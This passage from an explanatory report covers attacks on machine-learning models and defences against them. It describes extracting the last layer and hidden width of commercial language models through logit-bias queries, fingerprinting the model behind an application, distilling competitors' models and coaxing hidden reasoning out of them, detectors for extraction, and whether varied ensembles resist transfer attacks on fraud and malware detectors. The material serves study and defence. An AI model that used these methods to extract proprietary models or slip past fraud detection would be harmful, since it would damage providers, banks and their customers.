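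The method concentrates its queries near the surrogate's decision boundary, where a label is most informative. The attacker learns nothing by querying a payment that both models would obviously approve, but the label for a payment near the boundary shows whether the surrogate's boundary is in the right place.

In their comparison of five learning techniques, Papernot and colleagues also trained surrogates with 800 queries to digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Images altered using the surrogates fooled Amazon's model 96% of the time and Google's 89% of the time. Those 2016 models were undefended and did a simple task, so a modern system may take many more queries. But recovering a network of comparable difficulty from the kinks in its output took about three million queries. The surrogate had to share enough of the target's errors for attacks to transfer, but did not have to match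 its parameters or scores.

### Reading the last layer of a language model

The kink method works from the input layer upwards. Carlini and colleagues instead start from the output, and they have used their attack on commercial language models. Such a model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. To choose the next token, it first condenses the prompt into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden width. Its last layer then multiplies this list by a table of weights W to produce a score, known as a logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

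logits = W · g(prompt)

Here g stands for everything the model does before the last layer. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. One version of the open model LLaMA has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so each answer contains 32,000 logits that depend on only 4,096 numbers.

A model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two shows how this gives the width away. Suppose that three prompts produce these logits:

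(1, 2, 3, 0)

(3, 1, 4, 5)

(2, −1, 1, 5)

The third list is the second minus the first. Any further list would also be a combination of the first two, because the model computes all four logits from only two numbers. The attacker therefore keeps sending random prompts until new answers are just combinations of earlier ones. The number of independent answers, which is the rank of the matrix that the answers form, is the model's width.

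Real outputs contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore use singular values, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction, and estimate the model's width from the point where these values suddenly drop. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047 or 2,048. The estimate was almost exact for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a nominal width of 768 but an estimated width of 757. Further analysis showed that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

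An attacker can also recover W itself from the same answers, up to one ambiguity. Mixing the h hidden numbers in a reversible way and adjusting W to compensate leaves every logit unchanged, so an attacker cannot distinguish the two versions by querying the model. Apart from this ambiguity, the recovered weights of the six open models were at least 30 times as accurate as a random guess, and usually much more accurate than that.

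Commercial services did not publish all their logits, but some returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Customers might use this to discourage a word, for example. An attacker can add a large bias B to four tokens at once, which pushes them into the top five alongside the model's usual first choice. If y is the reported log-probability and z the original logit, then for a boosted token i and the first choice R

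zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

so each query reveals four logits relative to that of R. To find a width of 2,048, the attacker needs a little over 2,048 prompts and as many logits from each, which is about a million queries in this simple version. Withholding the log-probabilities would not necessarily help. An attacker could increase a token's bias until the model picks it, and the bias at that point would equal the gap between the two logits.

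Carlini and colleagues extracted the entire last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and confirmed that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They found the exact width of GPT-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI gave permission beforehand and helped confirm the results. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

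The last layer contains a small share of a model's weights, about 131 million of roughly 7 billion (2%) in the smallest LLaMA. The model's width is still useful to a competitor because it is often a good guide to total size, which OpenAI had declined to publish for GPT-4.

The attack could be far more damaging to a firm that has taken a public network and trained only a new final layer for its own task. The attacker can run the public part to calculate g for any input, so only the final layer is unknown. If the public network has a width of 768 and the firm returns exact scores, 769 suitable queries reveal every secret weight. Retraining the earlier layers as well prevents this, although the attacker may still have a good starting point.

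### Identifying the model behind an application

To exploit a public starting point, an attacker has to know which one the firm used. Many applications pass a user's question to another company's language model without naming the model. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identifies the model by sending prompts that different models tend to answer differently, then giving the responses to a classifier. Eight prompts were enough to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy, even when the application added its own hidden instructions.

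If 42 versions of a model are equally likely, keeping the choice secret hides 5.4 bits of information by Shannon's measure, and an attacker can recover most of it with eight questions. If the identified model is open, the attacker can download its weights and use it as a surrogate. If it is commercial, the attacker can experiment on it through the supplier, as with the rented image detector.

### Copying what a model can do

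A competitor values a large language model for its abilities, and can transfer these to another model without having the weights. The method is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is over firms that distil a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026 the US developer Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three developers generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Both the figures and the attribution come from Anthropic.

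| Firm accused | Exchanges alleged | Main abilities allegedly targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading of other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic describes resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts, in one case more than 20,000 at once, and replace each account it bans. Anthropic also claims that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

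Anthropic bases the attribution on internet addresses, payment patterns and request data, some of which it says matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It does not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check this evidence. The company also has a stake in the conclusion, since it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and presents the campaigns as a reason for them. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations.

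US agencies made broader accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the first three companies. The agencies claim that all six took billions of tokens from US models and that distillation is the core of their development.

Some details of the advisory are odd. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download. These may be slips in a long list. The larger gap in the evidence is that the number of tokens a firm collected does not show how much worse its models would have been without them.

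The accused firms have said little in coverage of these claims. Z.AI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about a later accusation by Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy dismissed similar claims, made in a White House memo, as "pure slander".

### Hiding the reasoning

Much of the recent effort to stop distillation concerns a model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before it answers. The reasoning shows another model how to reach the answer, which may itself be only a single number. Developers therefore often hide the reasoning or show only a summary, and distillers try to recover it. Anthropic says that DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

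OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign, begun by early July 2026, in which operators manipulated interactions with the model so that it reproduced its protected reasoning. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database. OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

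Both companies now claim large improvements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that its new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* explains that the company keeps reasoning from moving between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and bans or limits persistent offenders.

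OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports tests in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. In a second test, which targeted reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker in the first test would need about 500 attempts per success instead of about two.

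Both sets of figures come from the companies' internal evaluations. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it recognises, so its total would not include a distiller who evades its detectors. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that Anthropic admits it does not know how long the protection will last. The effect also depends on how much data a distiller needs. If the same reduction applied to the 13 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to MiniMax, between 130,000 and 1.3 million would remain. The lower figure is close to the size of the campaign Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek.

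Protecting only the exact reasoning may not stop a copier. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that researchers usually test defences too early, as soon as the copier has trained on the stolen data. A real copier would continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for its successes. Some defences that looked effective after the first stage failed after the second. Simple attacks using data easily available from current APIs improved the copy's reasoning as much as attacks that extracted the full hidden reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it lets the attacker reconstruct even an approximate version of the reasoning.

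OpenAI's own study suggests otherwise. In tests of cybersecurity skills, models trained on exact reasoning generally did better than models trained on summaries. Some of the advantage remained after reinforcement learning when the models could spend more computation on each problem. The two results may be compatible, because a summary could be less informative than the approximate reasoning that Javaheri and colleagues obtained. But OpenAI has an interest in showing that the reasoning it hides is valuable. Until outsiders repeat the comparison, I think hiding the reasoning is more likely to slow a distiller than to stop one.

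### Catching the copier

Single extraction requests often look like ordinary ones, so some detectors examine requests in bulk. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare a batch of 1,500 incoming requests with batches of known normal traffic. Their measure is

average similarity within the normal batch + average similarity within the incoming batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

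If both batches come from the same mix of requests, the result is close to zero. A large value means the incoming requests are more like one another than like normal ones. The detector needs no examples of attacks, because it sets its alarm level by comparing normal batches with each other.

Across 14 pairings of attack and normal traffic, it raised a false alarm on 0.3% of normal batches and caught every batch that consisted entirely of extraction requests. It also caught every batch in which extraction requests made up a quarter or more. It caught 93.7% of batches when the share was 10%, and 59.0% when the share was 5%, or 75 requests out of 1,500. A persistent attacker would still run a risk at 5%, because the detector would catch at least one of five such batches about 99% of the time if the batches were independent.

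To keep harmful requests at 5% of the total, an attacker has to send 19 innocent requests with each harmful one, which could make a large campaign very expensive. The resellers that Anthropic describes avoid this expense because they mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, who pay for their own requests. Detection was also weaker when extraction requests resembled normal ones in meaning, so an attacker who imitates the target's customers may need fewer innocent requests.

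A low rate of false alarms can still affect many honest users. Anthropic reports a rate below 0.1% for its classifier. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt and that the classifier catches 90% of them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would block 900 attempts and 999 legitimate requests out of every million requests. To make repeated attempts more expensive, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, so some honest customers will pay for requests that were wrongly blocked.

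### Altered answers and account checks

A provider can give a worse answer to a suspicious request instead of refusing it. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly changing the responses sent to suspected distillers to reduce what they gain. Secrecy helps here because a slightly worse answer reveals less than the refusals that Feng and colleagues exploited.

A worse answer can also mislead an honest user whom the detector flagged by mistake. Anthropic tried hidden safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and dropped them in June 2026. Willison (2026) quotes its explanation that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", whereas invisible ones had let it ship quickly with few false positives. Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off and apologised. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that suspected distillation requests now go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

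Hidden changes may not stay hidden from distillers either. The agencies say that the accused firms run quality checks to detect countermeasures. A distiller could, for example, send the same questions from several accounts and compare the answers. Honest developers are less likely to do that, so a hidden change may mislead them for longer than it misleads the distillers it was meant for.

Anthropic has tightened verification for educational, security research and start-up accounts, which it says fraudsters exploited most. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. OpenAI reports acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week. These numbers show that the companies are finding fraudulent accounts, but also that new ones remain cheap enough that people keep opening them. Both companies also share technical indicators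 with competitors, because campaigns move between providers and resellers.

There is little independent evidence on any of these defences. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defences on production services less than half as often as they test attacks. The companies can run such tests themselves, but they choose which results to publish.

Nearly all of these measures target attackers who need large amounts of data. A fraudster who wants a surrogate for evasion may need very little, and doesn't need the model's reasoning or most of its abilities. Eight hundred queries were enough for Papernot and colleagues to attack digit classifiers, which are simple targets. At the average rate in Anthropic's February figures, two accounts would send that many.

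## Do varied architectures stop a shared attack?

A surrogate trained on a few hundred of a model's answers imitates that one model. Some firms therefore run several models of different designs, hoping that an input altered to fool one will not fool the rest. Whether this works depends on how often the same input fools several models and on how many the attacker has to fool.

Suppose that a bank scores each payment with three models, and that a fraudster's altered payment fools each of them with probability 0.4. If the models fail independently, the chances are

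all three fooled: 0.4³ = 0.064

at least two fooled: 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

at least one fooled: 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784

If the models always fail together, all three chances are 0.4. Real models fall somewhere between this case and independent failure. We can represent this simply by assuming that a single outcome applies to all the models with probability ρ, and that they otherwise fail independently. The correlation between any two models' failures is then ρ.

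| Rule | Fraudster has to fool | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block if any model objects | All three | 6.4% | 23.2% | 40% |
| Block if most models object | At least two | 35.2% | 37.6% | 40% |
| Block only if every model objects | At least one | 78.4% | 59.2% | 40% |

Diversity helps a lot under the first rule, barely matters under the second and makes things worse under the third. The last row also applies to a fraudster who can choose among three banks that each run one model, since the fraudster needs to succeed at only one of them.

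Under majority voting, varied models can even be easier to fool than models that always fail together. If an attack fools each model with probability 0.7, it fools a majority of three models 78.4% of the time when they fail independently, compared with 70% when they always fail together. Voting among independent models makes the likelier outcome even more likely, so it helps the defender only when each model is more likely than not to resist the attack.

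The first rule, often called veto voting, produces more false alarms when the models err independently, though that independence also makes it effective against fraud. If each of three models wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate payments, together they block 5.9% when their errors are independent, but only 2% when they all err on the same payments.

### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

Software engineers have relied on a similar idea in N-version programming, where several people separately write a program for the same task and the system uses the majority output. When estimating how reliable such a system would be, engineers usually assumed that the programs would fail independently.

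Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a separate program they had checked extensively.

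Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave the right output on more than 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

The failures of some pairs of programs overlapped almost completely. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 tests, and one of the California programs failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same test.

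The shared faults mostly involved subtle points of mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who work separately still make mistakes in the same places.

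Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and they warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, complaining of inaccurate statements about their work. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA also found the assumption of independent failures problematic, arguing that experiments cannot justify it for software that must be extremely reliable.

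Machine-learning models should be even more likely to share mistakes, because they often learn from the same or similar data. Shared mistakes also matter more when there is an attacker. Knight and Leveson's programs failed together on only about 0.13% of random tests, but an attacker can search for inputs that make several models fail.

### Attacks that cross between architectures

Convolutional networks and vision transformers process images quite differently, so mixing them should be a good test of architectural diversity. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) measured how well attacks transfer within and between these families. It also compared ordinary models with adversarially trained ones, which are attacked during training and taught to classify the altered inputs correctly.

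They built attacks on eight small surrogates (four architectures, each with and without adversarial training) and tried the attacks on 16 larger targets. The attack, MIG, averages the surrogate's gradients over 20 versions of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, and adds momentum. It could change each colour value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, so lower numbers mean the attack transferred better. "Defended" means adversarially trained.

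| Surrogate → target | Neither defended | Only surrogate defended | Only target defended | Both defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional → convolutional | 27.3% | 22.2% | 46.7% | 9.0% |
| Convolutional → transformer | 52.4% | 34.7% | 54.9% | 19.3% |
| Transformer → convolutional | 41.1% | 34.3% | 49.4% | 23.8% |
| Transformer → transformer | 33.9% | 39.5% | 48.3% | 6.9% |

Using a different architecture family from the attacker's surrogate gives an undefended target some protection. Attacks from undefended convolutional surrogates lowered the accuracy of undefended convolutional targets by about 50 percentage points, from 77.5% to 27.3%, but lowered the undefended transformer's accuracy by only about 31 points, from 83.8% to 52.4%. However, an attacker who switched to defended convolutional surrogates could lower the transformer's accuracy by 49 points, nearly as much as the 50-point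 drop for convolutional targets. The comparison includes only one transformer target, so the exact figures may not hold for others.

On average, using a defended surrogate instead of an undefended one lowered accuracy from 32.9% to 26.6% for undefended targets and from 48.1% to 13.2% for defended targets. But an undefended surrogate often worked better when the surrogate and an undefended target were small and large versions of the same design. For example, attacks from an undefended EfficientNet-B0 left the larger EfficientNet-B7 with 14.4% accuracy, compared with 22.9% when the surrogate was defended.

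Awad and colleagues think that adversarial training makes models rely on features that other models also use. When they mapped which parts of an ostrich photograph most influenced one network's output, the adversarially trained version relied mainly on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied mainly on feather texture and patches of background. An attack on the bird's shape may therefore transfer to more models than an attack on its feather texture. This explanation is plausible, but a few example images are not strong evidence for it.

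Their result for undefended targets conflicts with that of Fenaux and colleagues, who found that undefended surrogates fooled these targets much more often than defended ones did. The size of the allowed changes may explain the difference. Fenaux and colleagues allowed changes of up to 4 on ImageNet, a quarter of the limit here, and disrupting features such as overall shape may take a larger change.

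The defended models in this experiment were also not very robust. They were trained to resist changes of at most 2, and direct attacks with changes of up to 5 cut their accuracy to 3–13%, so it is unsurprising that transfer attacks more than three times as large also worked. Models trained to resist larger changes might share fewer weaknesses at this size, or the attacker might need a larger change.

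Differences in architecture matter even less against newer attacks. OPS, the strongest attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, fooled undefended transformers on about 95% of images using one convolutional surrogate and the same limit of 16. At that success rate, requiring several undefended models to agree would add little protection, because the attack would fool three models at once about 86% of the time even if their failures were independent.

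### Different designs or different training?

An attack that transfers from one model to another might still fail against a group of models. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning Against Transfer Attacks*, tested groups of three, five and seven image classifiers that average their outputs. They varied the architecture, the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights), and the schedule that changes the size of those adjustments during training.

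In their standard groups, every member trained on the whole dataset. In the other groups, each member trained on a separate share of the data, with its own settings, such as the learning rate, found by trial and error. The researchers attacked all the groups with methods that use several surrogates at once, since an attacker who expects a group of models would probably do the same. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, and its last column gives the average share of images on which the attacks failed to change the group's answer.

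| Group | Members | Ordinary accuracy | Attacks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 88% | 31% |
| Standard | 7 | 94% | 37% |
| Separate data and tuning, one architecture | 3 | 87% | 60% |
| Separate data and tuning, one architecture | 7 | 81% | 74% |
| Separate data and tuning, several architectures | 3 | 85% | 66% |
| Separate data and tuning, several architectures | 7 | 82% | 76% |

Separate data and tuning made a large difference, but varied architectures added little. Across all the experiments, Andreina and colleagues estimated that varied architectures increased robustness by 0.8 percentage points, too small to distinguish from no effect. Varied optimisers and schedules did not help either.

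The paper attributes most of the improvement to separate tuning, which it estimates added 35 points of robustness. But the separately tuned members also trained on different images from one another, unlike members of the standard groups, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from tuning. Splitting the data may well have contributed, as it did in Szegedy and colleagues' test on handwritten digits.

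Splitting the data also makes the models less accurate, because each has fewer examples to learn from. The seven-member group with one architecture and separate data had an ordinary accuracy of 81%, compared with 94% for the standard group of the same size. A bank with only a few thousand confirmed frauds may not want to divide them among seven models. The improvement also did not appear on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, where the attacks already failed an estimated 95% to 96% of the time against the standard groups.

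### Training models to disagree

A designer can train models together and reward them for differing, rather than rely on separate training to make them differ. But accurate models have to agree on the right answer, so Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, rewarded networks for disagreeing about the wrong answers.

Take a photograph of a dog. One network might give a probability of 0.7 to "dog" and 0.3 to "cat", while another gives 0.7 to "dog" and 0.3 to "ship". Both are right, but their second choices differ, so a change that pushes the first network towards "cat" may not push the second the same way. To measure this, the method removes the probability of the right answer from each network's output and scales the remaining list to length 1. For two networks, the diversity is then

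1 − cos² φ

where φ is the angle between the two lists. It is 0 if the networks spread their remaining probability in the same way and 1 if they favour entirely different wrong answers. For more networks, the measure is the squared volume of the shape that the lists span, which again has a maximum of 1.

Training rewards the networks for high diversity and for keeping some uncertainty in their average output. The second reward is necessary because a network that gives all its probability to the right answer has none left to spread among the wrong ones. Pang and colleagues prove that with the diversity reward alone, the ideal networks would be completely certain, just as in ordinary training.

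This measure can't help a fraud model with only two possible answers. Removing the right answer leaves only one wrong answer, so every network's list is the same and the diversity is always zero. More generally, if there are more networks than wrong answers, the networks can't all favour entirely different wrong answers.

The method looked promising on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Pang and colleagues trained three small networks on it and attacked them with full knowledge of the group. When the PGD attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1 (about 5 out of 255), the diverse group was 30.4% accurate and an ordinary group 6.6%. The diverse group was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images, at 93.4% compared with 93.2%, although its individual networks were less accurate than those in the ordinary group. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes,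 the method improved accuracy against PGD by only five to seven percentage points.

However, the attacks were not very strong. PGD took ten steps, each a tenth of the maximum allowed change. Starting near the original image, it could move a pixel to the limit only if nearly every step went in the same direction, which left few steps for correcting mistakes. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later broke the defence with stronger attacks in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

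Pang and colleagues also showed that attacks built on one member of the diverse group transferred less well to the others. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) argues that if the method reduces transfer between networks, attacks built on an outsider's surrogate should also fail. This does not follow, because the surrogate can resemble every member of the group even if the members do not resemble one another.

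### Why different gradients are not enough

One attack can fool several models even when attacks on any one of them do not transfer to the others. Suppose that three models have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another. To a first approximation, an attack along one model's gradient has no effect on the other two, so a table of transfer rates would show no transfer. But the sum of the three gradients has a cosine of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each gradient, so a change along the sum that is 1.73 times as large as the one needed for a single model will fool all three.

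For K models with the same margin and gradient length, and a cosine of c between every pair of gradients, the smallest change that fools all of them is larger than the change for one model by a factor of

√(K / (1 + (K − 1)c))

| Cosine between gradients | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 3.16 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.46 | 1.89 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

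Adding models quickly stops helping unless their gradients are almost unrelated. If the cosine between gradients is 0.2, no number of models can raise the factor above 2.24. A group could do better if its members' gradients pointed in opposing directions, so that a change that fooled one model made another more likely to detect the attack. But this is hard to arrange among accurate models that learn from the same evidence. If large payments to strangers are often fraudulent, every good fraud model will tend to rate them as riskier.

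These figures also assume that each model's score changes along a straight slope. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so two gradients at right angles at the original input may point in similar directions a short distance away. Let β be the most that the target's gradient can change per unit of distance. For an attack of length ε built on a surrogate's gradient, the rise in the target's loss is then at most

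ε‖gₜ‖ cos θ + βε²/2

where gₜ is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients at the starting point. The first term is the estimate from before, and the second allows for curvature. Suppose that ε is 0.5, the target's gradient has length 1 and the two gradients are at right angles. The first term is then zero. If β is 0.4, the loss can rise by at most 0.05. If β is 8, the limit is 1, which is twice what a white-box attack would achieve on a straight slope. A high limit doesn't mean that the attack will succeed, but it does mean that dissimilar gradients no longer rule it out.

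Yang and colleagues (2021) therefore designed a training method, TRS, around a bound on attack transfer that depends on both gradient similarity and model smoothness. Neither is enough on its own, since Zimmer and Karame found that a smoother model can be easier to attack by transfer.

Another method, DVERGE (2020), aims directly at giving the models different weaknesses. This makes sense if models share weaknesses because they learn the same fragile patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues argued. But even models with entirely different weaknesses may fail together if an attacker can change enough of one input to exploit several of them. A fraudster might change the email address to fool one model, the time of the payment to fool another and the amount to fool a third.

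### Switching between models

A firm can also keep several models and use one at a time. If the bank picks one of the three models at random, and the fraudster's altered payment fools each with probability 0.4, the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.4. This is true however closely the models' failures are correlated, so diversity among the models matters only if the fraudster can try again.

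Independent failures help the fraudster if the bank picks one model at random to check each payment. The payment will fool at least one of the models 78.4% of the time, and the fraudster can resend it until the bank picks that model. If the models always fail together, resending a blocked payment won't help, because every model will block it.

Moving-target defences try to make this harder by changing the models over time or choosing among them strategically. Rashid and Such tested four of these defences on malware detectors in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*. The detectors use features such as the permissions a program requests, so the task is closer to fraud detection than image classification is. The attacker has to alter a harmful program so that the detector accepts it, without stopping the program from working.

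| Defence | How it is meant to change | What happened in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMTD | Generates new models when the system is idle | Its answers hardly changed |
| MTDeep | Chooses among models using a strategy from game theory | The strategy always chose the same model |
| Morphence | Replaces its models after a set number of queries | An attacker could estimate that number and stay below it |
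| StratDef | Chooses among models of different kinds for each query | Its answers varied, but altered programs often got through repeatedly |

So two of the four defences rarely changed models. Their designers had included a way to do this, but it did not work as intended on this task. A firm that buys such a product could check for this problem, as Rashid and Such's attacker would, by sending the same inputs many times and seeing whether the answers ever change.

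In Rashid and Such's transfer attack, the attacker sends the detector up to about 1,500 queries and uses its answers to train four surrogates of different kinds: a decision tree, a random forest (many decision trees combined), a neural network and a support vector machine. The attacker then alters harmful programs to fool one surrogate and keeps only the versions that fool at least three of the four. The idea is that an alteration that fools several kinds of model will probably fool whichever model the defence is using.

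Up to 96% of the altered programs evaded the weakest defence on each of two Android datasets, and up to 42% did so on a Windows dataset where the attacker could add features but not remove them. These rates count only altered programs that had already fooled the surrogates, so they overstate the share of all malware that an attacker could disguise. The difference may not matter much to an attacker with plenty of programs to choose from.

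Query attacks were more effective overall. The attacker copied features from harmless programs into a harmful one until the detector accepted it. Averaged across the defences, this worked for 72% and 90% of the programs in the two Android datasets and 69% in the Windows dataset. Evading most defences took fewer than 100 queries for an Android program and fewer than 150 for a Windows one. An attacker who knew which features were common in harmless programs could add those first, which generally reduced the number of queries.

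StratDef was among the most robust defences. On one of the Android datasets, the transfer attack got fewer than 1% of altered programs past it. But programs that did get through often got through again. When Rashid and Such submitted them 100 times each, the average success rate was 53% on the Windows dataset and 65% and 95% on the Android ones. At 53%, someone who sends the same program to three computers that each choose independently has about a 90% chance of getting it through at least once.

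Rashid and Such designed StratDef themselves, so other researchers should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on its ranking. They altered lists of features, not actual software, and checked the alterations against rules meant to keep a program working, but did not run any altered programs.

Veto voting, included for comparison, was also hard to evade. On the Windows dataset, no program from the transfer attack evaded it. As expected from the arithmetic, it also produced more false alarms than most of the other defences. A company that scans software can sometimes send disputed cases to an analyst, but this is harder for a bank that has to approve a purchase within seconds.

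Rashid and Such mainly recommend mixing different families of model, not just different neural networks, and changing models on a schedule that users can't influence. The defences with more varied models tended to do better, but having more models did not clearly help. Andreina and colleagues found that architecture hardly mattered, perhaps because they varied only the design of neural networks, which differ from each other much less than a random forest differs from a neural network. The malware defences that Rashid and Such compared also differed in how they changed models, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from the variety of models.

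### When each firm chooses its own model

A bank that uses several models can decide how to combine them, but across an industry the attacker decides which firm to target. Suppose three lenders each use one model, and a technique for disguising false loan applications has a 40% chance of fooling each model. On average the technique works at 1.2 lenders, whether or not the models fail together. If they fail independently, it works at all three only 6.4% of the time, but at one or more of them 78.4% of the time. If all three use the same model, it works at all three 40% of the time and at none of them the other 60%.

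The average losses can still differ, because a fraudster can test each lender first. A fraudster with 100 false applications could send one to each lender as a trial, then send the rest to a lender that accepted one. Not counting the trials, about 78 applications will succeed on average if the lenders' models fail independently, compared with 40 if the lenders all use the same model. Variety makes the fraudster more likely to find a weak lender, which then receives all the remaining applications. That lender may notice the surge, so the fraudster might have to spread the applications over several weeks or send fewer.

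The answer is different for the industry as a whole. Suppose there are 100 lenders and a technique has a 5% chance of fooling each lender's model. If the models are independent, the technique will almost certainly work on at least one, and on about five on average, but practically never on all 100. If the lenders share one model, there is a 95% chance that none of them suffers and a 5% chance that all of them do. The average number of victims is the same, but an industry can absorb losses at five lenders much more easily than simultaneous losses at 100.

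When lenders share a model, an attacker also incurs F, the one-off cost of finding out how the model behaves, only once. If the lenders used unrelated models, the attacker would incur F for each of them. Transfer narrows this difference, because what the attacker learns about one model may also work on some of the others. If the vendor sells access to anyone, the attacker can study the model through an ordinary account, as with the rented image detector.

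According to Awad and colleagues, defending one firm's model could also expose others, because a defended model makes a better surrogate for attacking them. They call this an ecosystem risk. It arises only if attackers can get the defended model or build a good copy of it. For image classification, they can already download plenty of defended models, so one more makes little difference. A newly defended model might matter more in a field such as fraud detection if attackers had no comparable public models to start from.

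Counting vendors or architectures is a poor way to judge how varied an industry's models are. The image experiments suggest that training data matters more than architecture. If so, two lenders using different vendors' models trained on much the same credit records could share more weaknesses than two lenders that trained the same product on completely different customers.

Lenders could measure this overlap much as Knight and Leveson did for their programs. If each of two models is fooled by 40% of the test attacks, and the models fail independently, 16% of the attacks would fool both. If the figure is near 40% instead, the second model adds almost no protection against those attacks. The test set should include attacks built to fool both models at once, because attacks built using only one of them can make the pair look more independent than it is.

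## How do these attacks fare against trading and fraud models?

An attacker has less freedom with financial inputs than with images, where any pixel can change a little without anyone noticing. A trader can add orders to a market but can't rewrite the last minute's prices, and a fraudster with a stolen card can choose the shop and the amount but can't change the cardholder's history. But financial data often reaches the model directly, with no camera or human reader in between.

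### Placing orders to fool a price model

A stock exchange publishes an order book, which lists traders' unfilled orders. Each order gives the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest price a seller will accept. Automated traders feed the book to models that forecast the next price movement, so anyone who can place an order can change the input to a rival's model.

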